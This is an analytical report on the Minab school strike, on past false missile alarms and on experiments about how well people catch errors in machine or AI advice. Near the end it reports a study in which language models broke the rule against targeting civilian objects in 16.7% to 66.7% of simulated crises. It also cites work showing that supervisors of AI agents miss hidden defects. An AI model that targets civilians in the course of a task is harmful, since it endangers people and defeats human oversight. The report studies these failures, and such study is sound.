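The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. An IRGC naval base was still next door. Walls and separate entrances had since divided the school from the military area, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings years before the attack, according to The New Indian Express.

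Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* adds, without naming a source, that the second missile struck after frightened children had gathered around their teachers. An Associated Press investigation established only that at least one American missile hit the school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

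The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that the missiles were American is strong. An initial internal military investigation found that US forces were probably responsible, as Reuters first reported, and a UN mission reached the same conclusion. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that in June President Trump, citing an investigation, said "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. His statement denies intent, but it is consistent with American missiles having hit the school by mistake.

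### How many people died

Nobody has published a final count, and most of the figures originally came from Iranian officials. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports the Iranian authorities' total of 168 and cites an internet blackout and a lack of access. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, used the same number in March but called it "a reported 168" (OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026)), so his statement is not a separate count.

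| Whose figure | All deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | No total in its breakdown | "At least 110", although its 66 boys and 54 girls add up to 120 |
| Iranian authorities, according to Amnesty International | 168 | 119, shown in a collage of photographs |
| UN mission, according to Gulf News | 156, after subtracting 22 deaths elsewhere from its minimum of 178 for two strikes | No separate figure |
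| Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times | No total | 123 |
| Defense One | 175 | No separate figure |

Estimates of the number of children killed are fairly close, at around 120. The totals differ more, perhaps because some include people who died or were identified later, though none of the sources explains the difference. Many articles call the school a girls' school, but the Iranian breakdown lists more boys than girls among the dead.

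### What the investigators reportedly found

Most public information about the Pentagon's findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg in September. Their account is detailed and mostly plausible, but nobody outside the government can check it against the documents.

At the time of the strike, the official database from which the US military develops targets still listed the site as an IRGC facility, although satellite images had shown changes there for almost a decade. In 2019 an analyst noticed some of these changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but according to The Decoder, that tool had no link to the target database. No public account names anyone whose job was to transfer the analyst's note to the database.

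Years later the staff had a chance to catch the error, but little time. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and the administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault. Planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. Over five days, that would average about one target every seven minutes, day and night. Teams could review targets in parallel, so this average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on the school. No public account gives that time.

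The proposed target still went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, legal advisers and commanders, and confidence in the military classification reportedly stayed high at every stage. The reviewers seem to have repeated one old judgment instead of each making their own. A fresh comparison of satellite photographs would have been a separate check, but military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one. Semafor also found a fair amount of public information showing a school on the base, so an internet search might have been enough to raise a doubt.

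Civilian-harm advisers might have made that search, since their job is to look for people a strike could hurt. But the Pentagon had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. One adviser could hardly have looked at 1,000 targets in a few days, so the cut removed this check for most of the list, whether or not anyone intended that.

Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. This looks like *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, but the staff may also have simply misunderstood what the product did. If Maven had no access to the 2019 note, it could not have displayed it. It could perhaps have warned that nobody had updated the entry for years, but only if somebody had built that feature.

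According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, sources told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. This account is compatible with the reviewers' misplaced confidence if the warnings were general ones about out-of-date entries and nobody applied them to this building. If someone had warned about this particular site, the reviewers' certainty would be much harder to explain. The inquiry's documents should show which warnings existed and who read them.

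### Whether the software was at fault

Palantir rejects the suggestion that Maven caused the failure. According to Hindustan Times, the company says there is no evidence that it did, and that Palantir is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Former officials who spoke to Semafor also blamed people rather than AI.

The first half of Palantir's defence is reasonable where it concerns the data, because the government's analysts classified the site and the government kept the 2019 note in a separate tool. The second half is harder to assess while the inquiry remains secret. A program can work as designed and still mislead its users about what it has checked. To judge whether Maven did, an outsider would need to see the training materials and what the screen showed next to the school's entry. The staff have less excuse if the entry's date was prominent,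 but Maven's design deserves some of the blame if it displayed a fifteen-year-old classification in the same way as one from the previous week.

According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir afterwards added tools to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence, look for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that Maven did not do these things well, or at all, on 28 February, but it does not prove that Palantir had promised them earlier.

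Several targeting experts hope that more automation could prevent such mistakes. NDTV reports one proposal to automatically compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and have a person review any mismatch. This seems useful because the comparison would not depend on the military's own database. It would have had a fair chance of catching the error at Minab, given how much information about the school was public. But staff who knew about the comparison might check even less themselves, and it would not flag a school missing from the public map.

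The mistake at Minab came before the launch, in the records and software staff used to choose the target. Calling Minab an AI strike can also draw attention to the missile instead. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A Tomahawk may qualify as semi-autonomous, but on the available evidence this one went where people had aimed it.

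### The UN mission and the American reply

In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in the city of Lamerd. Centcom denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not binding, though prosecutors could use it later.

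The mission concluded that the missiles hit the building the Americans had aimed at. It ruled out both a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the base next door. This agrees with the leaked account of the Pentagon inquiry, in which staff deliberately targeted the school because they mistook it for a military site.

The two accounts differ on why the building was a target. According to The Straits Times, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there and had not adequately verified it. The leaked account mainly attributes the targeting to the old database entry. They could both be true if planners thought the building belonged to the IRGC and then received a report that a commander was inside. In that case, someone had examined new intelligence about the building shortly before the strike, which would make the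 failure to look at a recent photograph harder to excuse.

The accounts also imply different degrees of blame. The mission held that failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted "recklessly as regards the possibility that this would happen". That finding is hard to reconcile with reviewers who were sincerely sure that the site was military, because people who are sure do not usually believe they are taking such a risk. It fits CNN's account better, because commanders who knew that many entries were stale and approved the list anyway would have known that some targets might be civilian, even if they did not know which. The mission's case for recklessness therefore looks stronger against whoever set the timetable and dismissed the warnings than against the lawyer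 or targeteer who handled this one file.

The White House did not address this reasoning in the response that Gulf News carried. Its spokesperson, Anna Kelly, accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. Neither offered another explanation of how the school became a target. The charge of bias is also a little hard to sustain, because the same report accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

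### The inquiry that the Pentagon has not published

US analysts normally assess a strike's damage in three phases. Within a week of the Minab strike, they had finished the first two, which cover basic matters such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the available intelligence on the strike. Military leaders had still not ordered this third phase by early July, according to CNN's sources, as reported by The Jerusalem Post. The sources called the delay unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

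The sources gave two explanations. One was that the first assessments had shown the case needed an independent inquiry, and the agency's review could not run alongside it. The other was political. One source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of what followed the agency's third-phase assessment, in June 2025, of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Press reports about that assessment undermined Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and General Jeffrey Kruse then lost his job as the agency's director. Both explanations could be true, but anonymous sources are weak evidence of anyone's motive.

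The independent inquiry began in March under a general from outside Centcom. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and gave their findings to Centcom in April. An official told CNN that the work then continued because the mistakes went back years. Centcom reportedly let only a few officers see the interviews. If so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran may not have learned what had gone wrong in this strike.

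On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing, which may be literally true if the report lacks only a signature.

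The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon would still decide when the report was complete, so it could delay the deadline by keeping the inquiry open. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations. In October negotiators were still working on a combined text. Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

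Cooper told Congress that Centcom was improving how it limits civilian harm, and in October the command held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies. The announcements Bloomberg described did not include restoring the nine posts the civilian-harm team had lost.

In late November, after the elections, the Russian regional news site 72news (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that there was still no official explanation for the cause of the strike. No public account names anyone the military has disciplined over it.

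## What have officers on duty done when a machine reported an attack?

The staff who approved the Minab target had days to find an old error and missed it, but officers who watch for incoming attacks have only minutes to judge a warning. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American and Soviet duty officers correctly judged that computer warnings of incoming nuclear missiles were false. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner that their computer was tracking correctly, and in 2003 Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft that their computers had misclassified.

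### How American officers checked a missile warning

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside a Colorado mountain, collected data from warning satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

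If anything looked like a launch, duty officers at the four posts talked it over by telephone. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, described three levels of conference:

- In a *missile display conference*, the duty officers compared what they could see, and the NORAD commander judged whether there was a threat.
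- A *threat assessment conference* brought in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could take early steps to protect forces from attack.
- A *missile attack conference* would bring in the president. Nobody had ever convened one.

Officers routinely held display conferences, the lowest level. In 1979 they held 1,544 about harmless events and another 78 about possible threats to North America. The satellites detect rocket motors by their heat, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Officers rarely convened a conference at the next level. They did so in March 1980 after a Soviet training launch, because one missile's possible path took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. They ended the conference five minutes later, when they established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, according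 to a White House memo held by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

The main safeguard was a check against independent sensors. A satellite detects the heat of a missile's motor, and radar then detects the missile itself, so a fault in one is unlikely to produce a matching false alarm in the other. The satellites and the newest radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's analysis on one screen with those sensors' reports on another. Most other radars, including those watching for intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD, so SAC had to rely on NORAD for their data.

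### NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the NORAD display showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Test software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a note to the national security adviser, relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation to President Carter. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to be confident the alarm was false, perhaps because it counts from a different moment.

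Meanwhile ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also reacted. Brown told Carter that no commander had raised the forces' alert level. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that both forces went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

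NORAD investigated the false alarm much as it would have been done for an aircraft accident. After four months of tests, the commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it, and blamed nobody by name. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that NORAD officials had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but were refused for lack of funds. The Air Force built a separate test centre after the false alarm.

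### NORAD, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller at SAC still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. SAC's display then showed intercontinental missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles.

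Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in ways that made no sense for an attack, and different posts saw different attacks. The incident still lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which the senators describe as a way to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference set off its own protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after the NORAD commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

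A failing 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers could see from the sensors that there was no attack, but they had no display of what their own equipment was sending. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, attributed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and software design. That seems fairer than blaming the chip, since its failure would have been harmless if the test message had not looked like an attack warning.

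On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as during the earlier false alert to find the fault, and they again reported missiles that did not exist. SAC again sent its crews out to start their engines. NORAD had by then changed a program to catch a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify the error, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter.

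The SAC controller seems to have been following instructions both times. He was supposed to alert the crews on any indication of attack, whether or not he believed it. Afterwards SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. NORAD changed the format of the test message and gave its officers a display of what they were transmitting. The Joint Chiefs restricted the movement of forces in response to unconfirmed warnings, according to a Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive's collection.

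The senators did not recommend punishing anyone. They concluded that the "human part correctly evaluated" the false data, and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. They were less sure that the same officers could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data, because there was "an air of confusion" even after everyone knew the alarm was false. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarm had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that officials blamed chips and tapes to avoid admitting that they had organised the system badly. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events at NORAD had continued despite the fixes.

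During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and told of an attack by 2,200 missiles. He was about to call Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better with a 3 a.m. call, since that alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. Washington time.

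### Serpukhov-15, September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, an early-warning bunker south of Moscow, on the night of 26 September 1983. A siren sounded, and the screen reported an American missile launch with the "highest" level of reliability. The system then reported four more launches.

Stanislav Petrov's job was to register launches and report them. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which draws on an interview with him, no rule limited how long he could think. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, but under the protocol they were a support service and he was supposed to rely on the computer readouts. He was suspicious because the alert was so strong and clear. The computer was supposed to put a target through 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a target could have passed them all under those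 circumstances. He has said elsewhere that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles.

Petrov called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He later said the odds that he was right had been 50-50, and he had to wait 23 minutes to be sure. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for a launch, and a program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed, according to RFE/RL.

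Forden, Podvig and Postol write in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) that the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and that Petrov judged it false in less than five minutes. He therefore didn't keep the alarm from his superiors, as the story usually has it, but gave them an assessment that he was best placed to make. A wrong assessment might not have started a war, because the Soviet Union seems to have organised its forces mainly to retaliate after an attack had landed. But if he had confirmed the alarm, it would have been much harder for anyone above him to wait.

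Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely and praised him. He said they also promised him a reward that never came. He told the BBC that he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. The army moved him to another post and he retired early. Petrov said he was treated this way because the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. That is plausible, but most of what the public knows about his treatment comes from him. His colleagues would still have learned from a reprimand for paperwork that questioning the computer could bring trouble, even when they were right.

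### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship had *Aegis*, a combat system that combines radar tracks and guides missiles. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the recorded data that the plane had climbed steadily along its normal route while transmitting a civilian identification code.

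Crew members instead told the captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending and speeding up as it approached. Rogers was responsible for deciding whether to fire, and his anti-air warfare officer was supposed to check the reports that reached him. Someone called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the warning. The commander of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The *Vincennes* sent radio warnings and got no answer. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat. Two missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

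Fogarty's inquiry suggested that stress and a fixation on the expected attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. The mistaken identification of an F-14 probably began when an operator picked up a military identification code from another aircraft that was still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Ambiguous information then seemed to confirm it.

The equipment was not entirely blameless. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. Someone had to read it off a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The correct data were therefore on board throughout, but in a form that a crew in the middle of a gun battle could easily misread. (What such recordings can prove in a dispute is a separate matter.)

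Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a recommendation to censure the anti-air warfare officer. Rogers kept his command and later received the Legion of Merit, a medal, for his service as the ship's captain.

### Patriot batteries, March and April 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that detects, classifies and engages aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew was responsible for confirming the target and had about one minute to do so. They believed the classification and fired, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

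This closely resembles the invented case of the sergeant at the airfield. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture. The board thought the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed its classification if the crew had held fire a little longer. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and taught them little about recognising false alarms.

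On 2 April, after its system reported a ballistic missile, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The British board's published findings deal with causes and do not record any punishment of the American crew that shot down the Tornado.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that friendly flights had outnumbered Iraqi missile attacks by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, a system that recognised every real missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 4,000 would be wrong half the time when it reported a missile. The crews needed to know that a missile report could be a poor reason to fire even if the system had been right in nearly every test.

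### What helped people get it right

| Case | Machine | People | Time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Wrong | Right | Six to eight minutes |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Wrong | Right, though SAC started engines anyway | A few minutes, in an incident of about 30 |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Wrong | Right | Under five minutes |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Right | Wrong | Three minutes and 40 seconds |
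| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Wrong | Wrong | About one minute |

These cases are too few to show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. The nuclear cases are also a biased sample, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and a war had followed, there might have been nobody left to investigate.

Independent evidence seems to have mattered most. NORAD's officers could check sensors that were independent of the faulty display, but the Patriot crew had no comparable source. Rogers had one in the *Sides*, but the view of that ship's commander did not change Rogers's decision. A second source therefore helps only if someone has the job of comparing it with the first and telling the person who decides. Petrov's example is not a reason for officers to generally trust their instincts over the computer, since on the *Vincennes* that would have meant trusting the crew's mistaken story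 over the data.

The cases with more time went better, probably because people could make another check. Time alone doesn't seem to have been enough, since Rogers had nearly as long as Petrov. It also helped that SAC could reverse its first response. A controller who wrongly starts the engines can order the crews to shut them down, so he, unlike a missile crew, can act before he is certain.

It is harder to measure how free the officers were to doubt the system. NORAD's officers dealt with harmless detections several times a day, and under their procedure they were expected to ask whether a warning was real. The SAC controller could doubt the display, but his instructions gave him no way to act on his doubt. Petrov thought a colleague with a purely military education would have passed the alarm on. The Patriot crews had learned to trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile might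 have killed them if they had held fire.

### The rule that people decide on nuclear use

Several governments have since promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" both in informing a president's decision and in carrying it out. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

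The US defence act for 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This statement of policy has no penalty attached, and it deals more clearly with carrying out an order than with the warning that might lead to one. A 2023 bill to deny funds for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control did not pass.

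Russia has made no comparable public commitment. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built *Perimeter*, a system that could pass launch orders to its missiles under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker still had to launch the rockets that would transmit the orders. Perimeter might therefore satisfy a rule requiring a person to act, although those officers would have had little evidence except the system's own report that their leaders were gone.

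In 2026 the rule still rests on national policies, one American statute and political declarations, and no treaty lets one nuclear power verify how another uses AI in its warning systems. The rule also leaves the president very little time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that a president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire land-based missiles before Russian ones arrived. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) called for major changes, partly so that nobody could push a president into retaliating in haste. A president in that position could not examine the radar data himself and would depend on duty officers to tell him whether the satellites and radars agreed. If software had combined the satellite and radar data before anyone saw it, those officers would need a way to look at each source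 separately.

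## How often do people catch a machine's mistake?

To measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, experimenters deliberately give them wrong advice and count how many follow it. The advice misled people less than a tenth of the time in some tasks and more than half the time in others.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, which also showed less of the aircraft. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

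People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background about 25%, and those who knew most about 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

These figures measure how much people relied on advice, which is good when the advice is correct, so they don't show how often people caught errors. Most participants could also barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who are guessing have no good reason to prefer their own answers to the machine's.

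*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the chance of switching to an AI's wrong answer, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The raw figures are lower, 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

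Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. That interpretation is doubtful. The paper describes the sample as rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but its 516 cadet rounds nearly match the expected total for all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cases in which cadets answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept their answer.

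The cadets' better performance doesn't prove that military training works either. They had scored 77% when practicing, compared with 52% for the civilians, and they knew more about AI. The statistical model adjusts for both differences, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, so something the survey didn't measure may explain the cadets' better performance.

### Harder judgments

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people much less to check. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. The robot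 told them that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but their accuracy after the robot disagreed was 53.8%, close to chance. People who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first seen enemies, so they seem to have taken the killing at least somewhat seriously. The experimenters did not try to reproduce real targeting procedures, in which a targeteer can normally look at the evidence again.

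Experts who can see the evidence still make this kind of mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

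People can also work hard at checking and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising AI agents that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. An investigator who read only their activity log might conclude that they had supervised the agents well.

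Evidence from serving personnel is thinner. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 36 active-duty US personnel who searched sonar scans of the seabed for threats while staying awake for more than 24 hours. In three of the four sessions, software highlighted possible targets, but it missed some real ones and flagged some harmless objects. The operators' accuracy held steady as they tired, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. In real missions, commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a threat. The session without software took place while the operators were alert, so the experiment can't show whether the software protected them from the effects of fatigue.

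Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey covered what shaped their trust in AI, but not whether they could catch its errors.

### Taking away the overseer's choices

If people are poor at catching errors, designers can block the options that look dangerous. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) explain that restricting an overseer's choices can make a system safer but may also weaken her responsibility for the outcome, which is a problem because organisations often employ an overseer partly so that somebody will be responsible.

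In one experiment, 274 online participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. One group could choose any of six actions. For the other groups, software greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they, the system and its developer were for it.

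Participants with only one action made better and faster decisions, but felt less responsible for the crash than any other group. They also felt they had done less to cause it and understood less about it. Participants with two actions, who still had a choice, felt about as responsible as those with six, but were no more accurate.

The better decisions are weak evidence for this kind of oversight. The software was always right in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, so participants who were offered a single action only had to click it to be correct. They rejected that action in 22 of 700 decisions. If the software had greyed out the right action by mistake, they could not have chosen it.

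The restricted participants blamed themselves less, but they did not blame the developer more. It is less clear whether they blamed the system more, since the paper's summary reports no change but one of its tests found a difference between the groups with one and six actions. These findings do not establish who *is* responsible. The Army could still hold the sergeant accountable for pressing the only button on her screen, even if she felt that the machine had made the decision. The participants were also not trained overseers, and the drone crashes were not real.

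### How many errors would get through

*Signal detection theory* helps explain what happens when a reviewer has less time. Suppose every target recommendation makes her more or less suspicious. Wrong recommendations make her more suspicious on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some good ones look odd. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong recommendations and of good ones, measured in standard deviations. Her *criterion* is how suspicious she has to be before she rejects a recommendation. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but also rejects more good recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between recognising that a system is behaving inadequately and deciding whether to override it.

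Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong targets and rejects 5% of the correct ones. These figures are illustrative, as is the effect of time described below.

- Wrong targets: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
- Errors caught: 10 × 0.60 = 6
- Errors that pass: 10 − 6 = 4
- Good targets rejected: 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Her sensitivity is d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.05) ≈ 0.25 + 1.65 = 1.90, where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If a shorter review halves her sensitivity to 0.95, she can either keep rejecting 5% of good targets and miss more errors, or become stricter and reject many more good targets.

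| Review | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets that pass | Good targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time | 6 | 4 | About 50 |
| Short, rejecting 5% of good targets | 2 to 3 | 7 to 8 | About 50 |
| Short, still catching 60% of errors | 6 | 4 | About 240 |

A commander in a hurry is unlikely to give up 240 valid targets, so seven or eight wrong ones will probably pass.

The real numbers could be very different. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that three language models broke the rule against targeting civilian objects at rates of 16.7% to 66.7% in simulated crises. Those models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use, so their results can't be used to estimate the error rate of a fielded system. The 60% catch rate may also be too high, given how the radiologists did.

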